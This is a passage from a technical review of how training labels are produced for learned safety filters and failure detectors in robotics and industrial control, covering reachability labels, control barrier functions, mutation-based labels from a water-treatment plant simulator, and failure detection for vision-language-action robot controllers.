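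Stopping the simulation too early causes the opposite error, because a car that is clear after 0.3 s may hit the obstacle after 0.4 s. The effect was small. The share beyond rescue rose from 2.52% with a horizon of 0.3 s to 2.60% at 0.5 s and stayed there for longer horizons. Vamsi and colleagues say it stops rising because every manoeuvre has brought the car to rest by then, but this can hardly be true of the full-throttle swerves.

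An exact calculation would consider every possible sequence of commands instead of a fixed list. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis does this by computing, for each point on a grid of states, a value whose sign shows whether any sequence avoids a collision. The amount of computation rises steeply with the number of state variables, because a grid with 100 points per variable has a million points for three variables and a trillion for six.

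*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) replaces the grid with a tree search that tries only the most extreme commands at each step, such as full left, full right and full braking. In systems whose motion depends linearly on the command, the best command is always one of these extremes. The search gives approximate labels for systems with up to 13 state variables.

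Derajić also builds a safeguard into the networks that learn from grid-based labels. Each network predicts only how much to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle to allow for the robot's motion, and this amount cannot be negative. Even a badly trained network therefore never scores a position inside a known obstacle as safe, though it can still underestimate the braking distance in front of one.

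### Inventing invalid examples

Recordings of a machine that works properly contain few or no invalid outputs, so several methods create artificial ones. They use labelled states to train a control barrier function, a network that gives each state a safety score. A filter then changes each proposed command as little as possible to keep the score from falling too fast. Vamsi and colleagues' filter works this way too. A safety judge would reject the command instead of changing it, but it depends on the same distinction between safe and unsafe.

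*Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism* (Tabbara and Sibai, 2025) describes the method of in-distribution barrier functions (iDBF), which perturbs the demonstrated actions. iDBF first trains a network to imitate the demonstrator, then samples random actions at each recorded state. If the network assigns an action a sufficiently low probability, iDBF labels the state that the action leads to as unsafe.

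This treats actions the demonstrator would not take as if they were dangerous. Suppose a demonstrator always holds 4 m/s when the cart is 10 m from the wall. Accelerating to 4.2 m/s over the next tenth of a second is then improbable, so the resulting state, about 9.6 m from the wall, is labelled unsafe, even though the cart needs only 1.8 m to stop from that speed. If another demonstration includes a cart doing 4.2 m/s at 9.6 m, the dataset contains the same state labelled both safe and unsafe.

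ROCBF instead labels states as unsafe if they lie at the boundary of the region that the demonstrations cover, as Yang and Sibai (2025) explain in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*. This avoids giving both labels to the same place, but the boundary of the data may not match the boundary of the safe region. In their test with an inverted pendulum, a pole that a controller has to keep upright, ROCBF wrongly classified states near the upright position as boundary states and labelled them unsafe.

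Yang and Sibai's method, ICL-CBF, infers the constraint from what the demonstrator avoided. It needs a simulator and a reference controller that pursues the goal but ignores safety. Yang and Sibai assume that the demonstrator follows the reference controller except where that would be dangerous. If the reference controller would drive straight through a region that the demonstrator went around, the region is probably unsafe.

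In each round of the method, a network learns to give high values to states that simulated runs visit and low values to states that the demonstrator visited. The simulator then repeats the runs while avoiding states whose value is above a threshold, and the network learns from the remaining differences. After the last round, the network labels a new set of reference-controller runs, which include states on both sides of the threshold.

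Yang and Sibai cite a proof that, under ideal conditions, this procedure recovers exactly the states from which no command can prevent a failure. A perfect look-ahead rule would mark the same states unsafe. In practice, a demonstrator may avoid a region for reasons other than danger, or may never have needed to go there. When Yang and Sibai's demonstrations stayed close to an obstacle, the method also marked the empty space further away as unsafe.

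They tested filters trained on each type of label, and a further filter trained on the same simulated runs as ICL-CBF but with correct labels. Two of their four tasks were keeping the pendulum within set limits and flying a simulated quadrotor to a goal without hitting the ground:

| Source of the labels | Collisions, pendulum | Collisions, quadrotor | Reached goal, quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed actions (iDBF) | 2.8% | 65.7% | 2.8% |
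| Edge of the data (ROCBF) | 5.0% | 75.0% | 0% |
| Inferred constraint (ICL-CBF) | 0.2% | 17.1% | 77.2% |
| Correct labels | 0.6% | 1.5% | 98.0% |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of the labels, because those filters learned from the same runs. On the pendulum, the difference was within the variation between repetitions. On the quadrotor, the inferred labels led to about eleven times as many collisions. Part of this increase came from a shortcut that saves computing time by searching a coarse grid of commands while the constraint is being learned. Without the shortcut, the collision rate was 9.3%.

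The "correct" labels for the quadrotor are only approximate, because they come from another trained network, which also guided the demonstrations. ICL-CBF's results depend strongly on the threshold, which Yang and Sibai set between 0.3 and 0.6 depending on the task. They recommend choosing it by performance on validation data, so an engineer needs a way to tell safe from unsafe before the method can supply the labels.

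### Marking every neighbour unsafe

Tabbara and Sibai tested an extreme way of inventing unsafe examples for a filter meant to keep a machine in familiar states. From every safe state in their data, they simulated one step with random actions and labelled every resulting state unsafe, however ordinary the action was.

They ran the test on Swimmer and Hopper, two simulated robots that have to move forward without exceeding a speed limit. The cost is the number of time steps above the limit divided by 20, so a cost of 1 means 20 steps. They trained five controllers for each robot and averaged the cost over them:

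| Filter | Average cost, Swimmer | Average cost, Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| All neighbours unsafe, medium network | 6.92 | 1.02 |
| All neighbours unsafe, large network | 6.63 | 1.90 |
| Ordinary iDBF | 5.1 | 2.23 |
| CCBF | 0.59 | 0.31 |

With the medium network, Swimmer spent about 138 steps per run above the limit, compared with 30 with no filter. Results varied a lot between controllers. One controller's cost on Swimmer rose from 1.65 to 13.63, while another's fell from 0.61 to 0.41.

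All the invented errors were cautious ones that marked safe states as unsafe, yet the robots broke the limit more often. Conflicting labels are a likely reason. If the method samples nine actions per state, about nine in ten labels in a densely recorded region are "unsafe", although every state there may be safe. Dangerous states further away get no labels, so the network cannot learn from the data to score them lower than safe ones. The filter then changes commands according to a score that has little to do with danger, and can steer a robot from a safe state into an unsafe one. A judge trained on such labels would more likely raise constant false alarms. It could not steer a robot this way, because it either leaves the command unchanged or hands over to the fallback.

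The spacing of the data matters too. In a two-dimensional navigation task with closely spaced recordings, ordinary iDBF cut the share of runs in which an imitation-trained controller reached its goal from 96.2% to 9.6%. In a version of the task that used camera images, it cut the share of runs with collisions from 36% to 14%, and the controller still reached its goal in 96% of runs. Tabbara and Sibai suggest that the recorded images were further apart, so the invented unsafe examples overlapped less with the safe ones.

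During training, their alternative, conservative control barrier functions (CCBF), simulates random actions from each safe state and lowers the scores of the neighbouring states they lead to, without labelling those states or requiring their scores to become negative. A state that also appears among the safe recordings can keep a high score. CCBF more than halved the average cost on both robots, while the average reward for moving forward fell only from 0.32 to 0.30 on Swimmer and from 0.29 to 0.28 on Hopper. The comparison with iDBF is not entirely even, because CCBF also learns from recorded unsafe states, which iDBF was designed to do without.

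None of these tests measures the braking-distance error. In the navigation task, the robot can stop instantly, so a state is safe whenever the robot is outside the obstacle. On Swimmer and Hopper, the labels record only whether the robot is above the speed limit at that moment, not whether it can still avoid exceeding it.

### Leaving the moments before a collision unlabelled

When a recorded run ends in a collision, the last state is certainly unsafe. The collision became unavoidable at some earlier point, but the recording does not show when. Suppose the cart holds 4 m/s until it hits the wall. Each half-second command to hold speed is valid until the cart is 3.6 m away, which is 0.9 s before contact, and invalid after. Labelling only the collision as invalid therefore leaves the last 0.9 s wrongly labelled as valid. Labelling the last 1.8 s as invalid is wrong for the first half of that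 period, when the commands were still valid.

In *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*, Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) mark the collision state unsafe and at first leave the nine time steps before it unlabelled, which cover 1.8 s in their simulations. For the first 200 of 2,000 training rounds, they train the safety network only on the labelled states. After that, the network starts to label the unlabelled states.

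To label a withheld state, the program first uses a second network to choose the command that should lead to the safest familiar state. It then computes the next state under this command. The program labels the withheld state safe if the safety network scores the next state as safe and a third network classifies that next state as similar to the training data. Otherwise, it labels the withheld state unsafe. It computes the label again whenever it draws the state in a later round.

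If the cart starts 1.8 m from the wall at 4 m/s, 0.2 s of full braking leaves it 1.1 m from the wall at 3 m/s, and it needs 0.9 m to stop. If the safe runs include carts that braked this late, the network should classify the next state as safe and label the starting state correctly. If the cart starts at 1.5 m instead, it would be 0.8 m from the wall after the same braking and still need 0.9 m, so no safe run can contain the next state. But if the demonstrators always braked early, neither next state resembles any in the safe runs, and both starting states are labelled unsafe, which is a false-invalid label for the one at 1.8 m.

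The method checks for familiarity because the network labels its own training data. Without the check, a network that wrongly scores an unfamiliar state as safe would then label the states leading to it as safe too. When Yu and colleagues removed the check, training converged noticeably more slowly.

Yu and colleagues also trained their method on 40 minutes of recordings in which a person drove a wheeled robot around pedestrians, 25 minutes of which came from failed runs. With moving pedestrians, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 test runs (93.3%), compared with 14 (46.7%) for a conventionally trained barrier function. The difference is large, but it may not all come from the unlabelled period, because their method also changes how the network learns from the demonstrated commands, which they say matters when the drivers vary in caution. A standard navigation program with no learned safety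 network succeeded in 26 of 30 runs, too close to 28 to show which is better.

An engineer can leave a gap in space in the same way. In their two-dimensional task, Tabbara and Sibai label positions inside the obstacle unsafe and positions at least 3 units outside it safe, and they leave the band in between out of the training data. In the camera version, they label the whole band unsafe instead, which builds in a safety margin but deliberately introduces some false-invalid labels.

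### Margins and unequal penalties

Even with good labels, a trained network makes mistakes near the boundary between safe and unsafe. One remedy is to demand a higher score before accepting a state. The networks that Vamsi and colleagues trained on their look-ahead labels got the sign right for 99.7% of states near obstacles and 99.4% near walls. They then measured the share of unsafe states that the networks accepted at three margins:

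| Required score | Unsafe states accepted, obstacle | Unsafe states accepted, wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The margin of 0.2 was chosen because it was the smallest one tested at which no unsafe state got through. The same states were used to choose the margin and to check it, so a few unsafe states might still get through in a fresh sample.

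In the driving tests, the whole filter with this margin prevented every unsafe run. At 4.0 m/s, the planner alone collided or left the track on 12 of 200 layouts, and with the filter it did so on none. But stalled runs rose from 20 to 31, while successful runs rose only from 168 to 169. It is unclear how much the margin contributed, because the filter also prevented every accident on those 12 layouts when its margin was set to zero. The car then reached the goal on 9 of them, compared with 8 when the margin was used.

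Adding a margin cannot fix a labelling rule that is systematically wrong. For the cart at 4 m/s, adding 1.6 m to the short-window rule gives the correct boundary. At 2 m/s the rule needs only 0.4 m, so a 1.6 m margin causes false alarms. At 8 m/s it needs 6.4 m, so the same margin still leaves misses.

The other common remedy is to penalise the two types of error differently during training. Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) do this in *Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems*, where they predict the conditions, such as aircraft mass, under which a control system will meet its requirements. They label each condition by simulating a run, then train a support vector machine with a higher penalty for calling an unsafe condition safe than for the reverse. They warn that this may make the classifier call more safe conditions unsafe.

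A version of the cart example shows how large the trade between misses and false alarms can be. Suppose distances are evenly spread from 0 to 10 m, and 30% of carts carry a load that the judge cannot detect and that lengthens the distance needed from 3.6 m to 4.4 m. Between those two distances, which cover 8% of outputs, the command to hold speed is invalid for 30% of the carts. With equal penalties, the judge does best by accepting all of these outputs, which makes 2.4% of all outputs misses and causes no false alarms. If the penalty for a miss is nine times that for a false alarm, the judge does best by rejecting them all. This eliminates the misses but makes 5.6% of all outputs false alarms, so the total error more than doubles. Raising the penalty for misses has the same effect as lowering the judge's threshold, and neither helps where every label is wrong.

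Quindlen and colleagues also use the classifier to decide what to simulate next. Their program picks the condition whose score is closest to zero, where the classifier is least certain. Suppose the cart's simulator has shown that holding speed is invalid at 2 m and valid at 6 m. Testing the midpoint of the remaining range each time would locate the 3.6 m boundary to within a centimetre after nine more runs. This saves a lot of computing when each simulation is slow. However, the classifier can be confidently wrong about an invalid region that no early simulation hit. Quindlen and colleagues note that testing on held-out simulations may not reveal this error, since they come from the same poorly covered data.

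### When the simulator is wrong

The correct labels in these experiments are correct for the simulator. Derajić defines an unsafe state as one in which a collision is unavoidable "under the assumed models". If a real car has weaker brakes or less tyre grip than in the simulator, a correctly calculated label can be false for that car.

Vamsi and colleagues computed their labels by running the backup manoeuvres through a neural network trained to imitate the simulated car, rather than through the simulator itself. After one second, the network's predicted position was typically 8.5 cm from the simulated one. That is accurate enough for most states, but an error of that size could flip the label of a state in which the best manoeuvre clears the obstacle by only a few centimetres.

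They also tested the filter on a car that differed from the one used for training. They trained the networks with a friction coefficient of 1.0, then lowered the simulated car's friction to 0.85 and 0.70 without retraining. With less grip, some swerves that would have saved the original car no longer work, so some of the labels become false-valid. Even so, the filtered car was unsafe on none of the 16 layouts at 0.85 and on one at 0.70, compared with three and seven for the planner alone. This suggests that moderately wrong labels can still produce a useful filter, though 16 layouts are too few to estimate how often it would fail.

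A larger error in the model made the car unsafe far more often. For comparison, the team ran a conventional filter whose equations ignored tyre slip and the delays in the steering and motor. It had no training labels but, like a computed label, it relied on an assumed model. At 4.0 m/s the car was unsafe on 70 of 200 layouts with this filter and on 12 without a filter. At 3.5 m/s the figures were 58 and 1. All these tests used a simulated car, and Vamsi and colleagues list the transfer to hardware as an open problem.

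## Simulation experiments that get invalid outputs from altered controllers

Researchers can also get invalid outputs by altering a working controller, running it in a simulator and recording what follows. Most alterations have no effect, so a rule that marks everything from an altered controller as invalid mislabels many valid outputs. Even a judge that detects the failures in its training data can miss nearly all failures of another kind.

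### How the water-plant study made its data

*Learning from Mutants* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2018) uses a simulator of Secure Water Treatment, a small but fully working purification plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The plant has six stages, each with an industrial computer that reads sensors and switches valves and pumps. The control programs consist of nested if-statements and repeat every 5 ms. The simulator runs direct translations of these programs. It models only the flow of water, not the chemistry, so the data consist of the levels in five tanks.

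The aim was a classifier that notices when the plant stops behaving as its programs should make it behave, for instance because an attacker has changed one. Chen and colleagues made the training data in six steps:

1. They chose 20 starting states, including some with full or empty tanks, and ran the original programs from each for 30 minutes.
2. They copied the programs and made one random edit to one of them. An edit could turn "a > b" into "a ≥ b", replace "and" with "or", or replace an if-condition with "false" so that the branch never ran. They made 700 altered copies this way.
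3. They ran every copy that compiled from the same 20 starting states, again for 30 minutes.
4. They cut the runs into pairs of readings, each consisting of the five tank levels at one moment and the same levels 250 ms later.
5. For each pair from an altered run, they set the original simulator to the first reading and ran it for 250 ms. If it ended at different levels from the second reading, they labelled the pair abnormal. If it ended at the same levels, they discarded the pair.
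6. They thinned out the abnormal pairs to roughly match the number of normal ones, which left 1.68 million pairs in total. They trained a support vector machine on a random 70% and tested it on the rest.

The edits come from mutation testing, in which software engineers plant small errors in a program to see whether their tests catch them. Chen and colleagues expected small edits to produce behaviour close to the boundary between normal and abnormal, and to resemble those of an attacker trying to stay unnoticed.

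### Why the origin of a run is a poor label

Only 91 of the 700 altered copies ran and had a physical effect from at least one starting state. An edit may have no effect because it sits in a branch that never runs, or because it changes a comparison without changing its result for the values that occur. *Towards Learning and Verifying Invariants of Cyber-Physical Systems by Code Mutation* (Chen, Poskitt and Sun, 2016) describes the same problem in the team's earlier pilot, where 14 of 20 hand-made alterations produced runs equivalent to normal ones.

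Suppose 70% of the data from altered programs is really normal, as in the pilot, and the altered programs supply as much data as the original. For every 100 normal pairs from the original program, labelling by origin would label 70 normal pairs from the altered programs "abnormal", so 41% of all normal pairs (70 of 170) would be mislabelled. By the threshold formula in the theory section, a classifier with a cutoff of 0.5 would then reject any pair with more than a 15% chance of being abnormal.

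Even an alteration that has an effect may not have it immediately. A tank may need ten minutes to reach the level at which the edited line runs, and the data recorded before then is normal. Rerunning the original program also removes the pairs from this period, because it tests each pair separately.

The study's own attack tests show what happens without this step. In two simulated attacks, a false sensor reading drifted by 1 mm per second, and the classifier labelled only 63% and 57% of the pairs after the start of the attack as abnormal. But the water behaved normally until the false reading reached a level at which a program switched a valve or pump, so some of the apparent misses were correct answers. From then on, the classifier labelled over 99% of the pairs as abnormal in both attacks.

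### What the classifier achieved

Accuracy rose with the number of altered programs and then levelled off:

| Altered programs | Programs with an effect | Accuracy on test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 23 | 63.01% |
| 400 | 31 | 83.01% |
| 500 | 62 | 90.07% |
| 600 | 76 | 91.04% |
| 700 | 91 | 91.05% |

The first figure is odd because cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the training data and tests on the rest, gave 81.91% for the same 300 programs. With this many pairs, two random samples from the same data should give similar results. Chen and colleagues do not explain the gap.

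A wider range of alterations also made the task harder. In the pilot, a linear classifier reached 98.41% on data from six altered programs. With 91 effective alterations, a linear classifier reached 63.34% and a more flexible one reached 91.05%. A high score on a few failures can therefore mean that those failures were easy to separate.

The final classifier recognised 99.28% of normal pairs and 82.82% of abnormal ones. Its overall accuracy of 91.05% is the average of the two, because the test data contained about equal numbers of each. In a working plant, nearly all pairs are normal. If 1% of pairs were abnormal, among 10,000 pairs the classifier would catch 83 of the 100 abnormal ones and raise 71 false alarms. At four pairs a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.72% means about one false alarm every 35 seconds.

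The attack tests avoid this problem by combining results from many pairs, but a safety judge cannot wait for that many results. Chen and colleagues counted an attack as detected if the classifier was right on more than 85% of its pairs, and they counted the two slow attacks as detected eventually. By this standard, the classifier detected 47 of 55 attacks, including all 15 that tampered with sensor readings or with commands to valves and pumps. The other 40 attacks were new random edits to the programs, and the eight of these that it missed had little effect on the tank levels.

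### Different from normal is not the same as unsafe

The relabelling step tests whether the original program would have produced a different result, not whether the altered program did any harm. Suppose the cart's original controller starts to brake 5.0 m from the wall, and an edit replaces the braking condition with "false", so the cart holds 4 m/s until it hits the wall. From 5.0 m onwards, the original controller would have braked, so the step labels every output abnormal. But holding speed for half a second is valid as long as the wall is at least 3.6 m away. If an engineer read "abnormal" as "invalid", the labels between 5.0 m and 3.6 m would be wrong, which is 28% of the labels over the last 5 metres.

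Faults in the original controller cause the opposite error. If the controller starts to brake only at 3.0 m, it still holds speed at 3.4 m, which is invalid. The method labels this output normal because the original controller produced it. The same can happen in the water plant, where levels that are too high or too low can damage equipment. Some runs start with full or empty tanks, and the method labels whatever the original programs do from there as normal.

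Engineers can avoid both errors by using altered controllers only to produce outputs, then labelling those outputs another way, for example with the look-ahead test from the previous section. Rerunning the original controller still helps them find the moments when an edit changed the output.

The water-plant classifier also has an easier task than a judge, because its input includes the tank levels 250 ms later. A judge has to decide before it can observe any effect. To make training data for a judge, an engineer would store the command the altered program sent and leave the later levels out of the input.

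### Neighbouring readings in training and test data

The random split makes the 91.05% look more reliable than it is. The 20 normal runs last ten hours in total and supply about half of the 1.68 million pairs, or roughly 23 normal pairs per second. Tank levels hardly change from one pair to the next, so a pair's direct neighbours are near-copies of it. In a random 70/30 split, 91% of test pairs have at least one direct neighbour in the training data (1 − 0.3 × 0.3), so a classifier could score well by memorising the training data. Cross-validation has the same weakness because it splits the same pool of pairs.

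Chen and colleagues also tested the classifier on normal runs from five new starting states, and it labelled them all correctly. But as they point out, a classifier that labels everything normal would pass this test too. The 40 new program edits are a better test because none were in the training data, although these runs began from the same 20 starting states. Twenty of the edits were in the program for stage 3, and none were in the program for stage 2. To measure performance on new failures, an engineer can use each altered program, and each starting state, for either training or testing but not both.

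### From a deterministic simulator to a physical plant

The simulator gives the same result every time it starts from the same state, so any difference from the original program's result must come from the edit. On a physical plant, sensor noise alone would make almost every pair of runs differ. Chen and colleagues note that comparing data from the real plant would require a tolerance.

The tolerance can hide real faults. Suppose a pump that should be off lowers a tank by 0.5 mm per second, and the sensor readings fluctuate by 1 mm. In 250 ms the level falls by only 0.125 mm, so a tolerance wide enough to ignore the noise would also discard these pairs. After ten seconds the difference is 5 mm, well above the noise. A classifier that needs the later reading would respond ten seconds late, but a judge that receives only the command can learn from labels that took ten seconds to establish and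 still respond without that delay.

Engineers also cannot return real water to an earlier state thousands of times to rerun the original program. They would need a simulator to predict what the original would have done, and differences between the simulator and the real plant would then cause some wrong labels. Altered programs can also damage the plant. In the pilot, Chen and colleagues say that a technician must be present when altered programs run on the real system, and they suggest screening the alterations in the simulator first.

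### Other ways to produce failures

*Code Integrity Attestation for PLCs using Black Box Neural Network Predictions* (2021) changes the inputs to the water plant's programs rather than the programs themselves. It first changes groups of inputs at random and records which changes affect a program's output, so that later effort can go to the inputs that matter. Ranking program lines in a similar way could reduce the number of edits that have no effect.

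In *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) trained a network to estimate the collision risk of a simulated robot's next command. To include enough dangerous states, they combined data from controllers that pursued the task, acted at random, avoided obstacles or sought collisions. The labels come from the distance to the nearest obstacle, so a safe moment in a collision-seeking run can still be labelled safe.

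One of their labels also measures how much of the next few steps in the recorded run the robot spends too close to an obstacle, with earlier steps counting more. Like the labels of Mao and colleagues, it depends on what the controller did afterwards, so the same output can be labelled high risk in a collision-seeking run and low risk in a cautious one.

Corrections and an emergency controller based on these risk estimates reduced the share of runs with a collision in a large simulated maze from 65.3% to 41.3%. The reduction was from 70% to 44% when Chen and Nan added a narrow wall that was absent during training, and from 78% to 66% when they briefly forced the robot towards danger. The last test is harder because nothing can correct the robot during the push. Chen and Nan did not compare different mixtures of behaviour, so the results do not show how much the collision-seeking data helped.

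They also warn that recordings made while the safety system is active could teach the network to underestimate danger, because rejected outputs could be paired with the fallback's safe stop.

In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) turned successful robot runs into failures. In a simulator, they changed the robot's actions, for example by leaving the gripper open or making it miss the object. For recordings of real robots, they kept the images and changed the instruction, so a successful attempt at one task became a failed attempt at another. In other examples, they replaced the final image with the first one, as if the robot had achieved nothing. These are failures to complete a task, and they may still be safe.

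**Transferred failures.** In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) transferred the robot's movements from recorded failures to scenes from successful runs. A world model, a network that predicts video from a starting image and a series of movements, generated what would happen next. From 108 attempts they selected 75 clips that showed a failure, of which 69 showed the intended failure and six showed a different one. They labelled all the clips by what was visible, which avoids the mistake made with the water plant. However, the labels are correct only for the generated video, and a real object might have moved differently.

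### Whether a judge recognises failures from another source

Published detectors of industrial attacks often report detection rates above 99%, but their training data include the same types of attack as the test data. *A False Sense of Security?* (2022) reports that when researchers left attack types out of the training data, the detection rate for some types fell to between 3.2% and 14.7%.

A small share of unfamiliar failures can therefore account for most of a judge's misses. Suppose a judge catches 99% of failures of the types it trained on and 10% of all others, and one in five real failures is of an unfamiliar type. It then catches 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 10% ≈ 81% of failures and misses 19%, although a test on familiar types would show a miss rate of 1%.

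Leaving out one failure type at a time estimates this loss, but only for types that somebody has already thought of. For instance, *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) divides robot failures into erratic movement and lack of progress on the task, and acknowledges that these two categories may not cover every failure. To check their own list against failures that arose without deliberate changes, Pacaud and colleagues ran a learned controller on 92 simulated tasks and sorted three failures per task by hand. The distribution was similar to that of their artificial failures.

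A similar mix of failure types was not enough to make training in one setting work in another. Pacaud and colleagues trained the same vision-language model on simulated failures, on altered real recordings and on both, then measured the share of correct verdicts:

| Training data | Simulated failures | Altered real recordings | Three other real-world test sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No failure training | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65–0.75 |
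| Simulated failures | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Altered real recordings | 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.68–0.77 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.78–0.85 |

Training on only simulated or only real data greatly improved results on the same kind of test but barely helped on the other kind. On one of the three real-world sets, training only on simulated failures reduced accuracy from 0.75 to 0.66. Training on both kinds of data gave the best results on every test, but part of the gain may come from having more data. The combined set has about 31,000 training examples, compared with 18,000 simulated and 13,000 real ones, and accuracy also rose when Pacaud and colleagues used more of the combined data. The figures do not separate misses from false alarms.

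Santhosh and colleagues measured how much generated failures add to real training data. A detector trained on 66 real runs caught 28 of 36 failures in a separate recording session and raised false alarms in 5 of 41 successful runs. After they added the 75 generated clips to the training data, it caught 33 failures and raised no false alarms. This gain is useful but rests on five extra failures. All 36 failures were dropped, slipped or missed objects, which the real training data already included, so the test does not show whether generated clips help with new types of failure.

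The controller that produced the training data matters too. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, trained failure detectors on runs of one learned robot controller and tested them on runs of another. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a failed run gets a higher failure score than a successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. A detector trained on a controller called π0.5 reached 0.94 on runs of another controller, ACT. A detector trained on ACT reached only 0.56 on runs of π0.5, although one trained and tested on π0.5 reached 0.87.

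Zhang and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from recoveries. In one task the robot has to pick up a toy lion and then a banana. If ACT misses the lion, the run may fail, whereas π0.5 may pick up the banana and go back for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT can learn that a missed lion means failure, and raise a false alarm when π0.5 is about to recover. The same could happen if an engineer deliberately weakens a controller to collect more failures, for example by using a copy from early in its training, because the weak copy makes many mistakes but rarely recovers from them.

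## Experiments on labelling whole robot runs against labelling moments

Most recorded robot runs have a single label, success or failure, because a person can quickly see whether the robot finished its task. A safety judge needs a label for each controller output, so researchers often copy the run's label to every moment in the run. This labels the normal start of a failed run as failure, and labels a mistake as success if the robot later corrected it and finished the task. Labelling moments by hand avoids both errors but takes far longer. In simulated tests, a few hand-labelled runs made a failure detector much better for one robot controller and no better for another. They helped only after the detector had trained on a larger number of quickly produced, inaccurate labels.

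### One label for every moment

The controllers in these experiments are vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction, such as "close the drawer", into arm movements. Three appear repeatedly: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. OpenVLA outputs one action at a time, while the other two output a short sequence of actions, of which the robot executes the first few before the model outputs a new sequence from new images.

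*SAFE* (2025) introduced a small detector whose input is the VLA's internal state, the numbers in its last layer just before they become an action. The detector can therefore score an action before the robot carries it out, as a safety judge must, and it adds less than a millisecond to each decision. In the simpler of its two versions, a network gives each moment t a number pₜ between 0 and 1, and the failure score sₜ is the running total p₁ + … + pₜ. For a run of T moments, training minimises

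- (1 − s₁) + (2 − s₂) + … + (T − s_T) if the run failed;
- s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T if it succeeded.

The first sum is smallest when every p is 1, including those from before anything went wrong. It also gives the most weight to the start of the run, because p₁ is in all T totals while the last p is in only one. The label "failure" is least likely to be right at these early moments.

Suppose a robot arm always approaches an object in the same way, and half of the runs fail later. Half of the labels on the approach are then "failure", although the approach is always correct. In the formula from the theory section, η is 0 and a is 0.5 for these moments, so a network that fits the labels learns a failure probability of 0.5. It would learn the same probability if failures were rarer, because *SAFE* weighted the data so that failed runs and successful runs had equal total weight.

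The copied label is accurate if the detector's task is to predict whether the run will fail. On simulated runs of π0-FAST, the detector flagged 40% of the failures after just the first moment. Little can have gone wrong by then, so the detector probably recognised tasks or starting positions that often end badly. That forecast may help an operator, but it doesn't mean the first command was wrong.

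When a robot misses an object, tries again and finishes the task, the copied label is wrong in the opposite way, marking the miss as a success. But the miss is not necessarily an invalid output, because failure in these studies usually means only that the robot did not complete its task.

*SAFE* reports its detector's AUROC, which is the AUC from the previous section expressed as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing. The detector averaged 78 on simulated tasks it had not trained on. On a real robot arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, it scored 87 on tasks it had trained on but only 64 on the others.

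Run length can inflate such scores. LIBERO, the simulator used in most of these tests, stops a run when the robot succeeds or time runs out, so failed runs are always the longest. A detector that only measured elapsed time would separate failed runs from successful ones perfectly. To prevent this, the team cut all runs of a task to the length of the shortest run before scoring them.

### Marking when a failure begins

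In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) recorded 500 simulated runs for each of the three VLAs, 50 on each of ten long tasks. π0 succeeded in 81.4% of its runs, π0-FAST in 61.4% and OpenVLA in 53.8%. The team went through each run frame by frame and marked the failure onset, the first moment when the robot clearly departed from its task, for example by missing an object or getting stuck. If the robot recovered and finished the task, they also marked the moment of recovery. They labelled every moment from onset to recovery, or to the end of a failed run, as "failure".

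*SAFE* also marked onsets, but it used a different rule and did so only in failed runs, to check its results. It asked annotators to choose the moment when they would take over from the robot, which in practice came after the robot had been stuck for a few seconds or had retried a grasp a few times. If a robot misses an object four times, its failure may start at the third miss under this rule and at the first under the other.

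Both rules also mark the mistake when it becomes visible, which is after the command that caused it. If the arm descends 3 cm to the left of a cup, the miss becomes clear only when the gripper closes. The command that sent the arm to the wrong place is therefore labelled normal, and a judge trained on these labels would learn to accept it.

### Combining cheap labels with a few accurate ones

Marking every run by hand is too expensive for routine use, so Ma and colleagues designed their method to need few hand labels. They trained on runs from three tasks and tested on the other seven. The training set had 90 runs, and the detector could use hand labels for only 14 to 23 of them. (They describe the budget once as 15% of the training runs and once as 15% of all runs on the three tasks.)

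Training began with weak labels, approximate labels that a program calculates from the robot's actions without any human help. The program combines three signals:

- how much the new plan differs from the previous plan for the same future moments;
- how large the actions in the whole plan are;
- how large the actions that the robot will execute before replanning are.

For each signal, the program adds the current value to a running average, which smooths out brief jumps. It then takes a weighted sum of the signals and rescales it to a label between 0 and 1, where a higher label means the robot is more likely to be failing. OpenVLA plans only one action at a time, so for that model the program compares each action with the one before it.

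After this first stage, the detector gave every moment a failure probability p. The team measured its uncertainty by the entropy, −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p), which is 0.69 at p = 0.5 and 0.20 at p = 0.95. They averaged the entropy over each run, then trained the detector further on the runs with the highest averages, using hand labels. A run that the detector gets confidently wrong has low entropy, so this procedure tends to leave it out.

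The table gives the AUROC for single moments on the seven unseen tasks. All rows use the simpler type of network, which scores moments one by one.

| Training labels | π0 | π0-FAST | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-run labels (SAFE) | 76.6 | 81.9 | 64.7 |
| Hand labels only | 61.8 | 78.6 | 38.0 |
| Weak labels only | 30.7 | 73.3 | 61.3 |
| Weak labels, then hand labels for random runs | 78.3 | 73.3 | 63.9 |
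| Whole-run labels, then hand labels for uncertain runs | 80.1 | 80.3 | 58.2 |
| Weak labels, then hand labels for uncertain runs (FailureSpot) | 90.5 | 85.8 | 63.0 |

The full method improved on whole-run labels by 13.9 points for π0 and 3.9 points for π0-FAST, but was slightly worse for OpenVLA. The small differences mean little, because when *SAFE* repeated its own π0 test with different held-out tasks, the standard deviation was about 12 points. For π0-FAST, a detector that needs no training and only measures how much successive plans disagree already reached 83.9.

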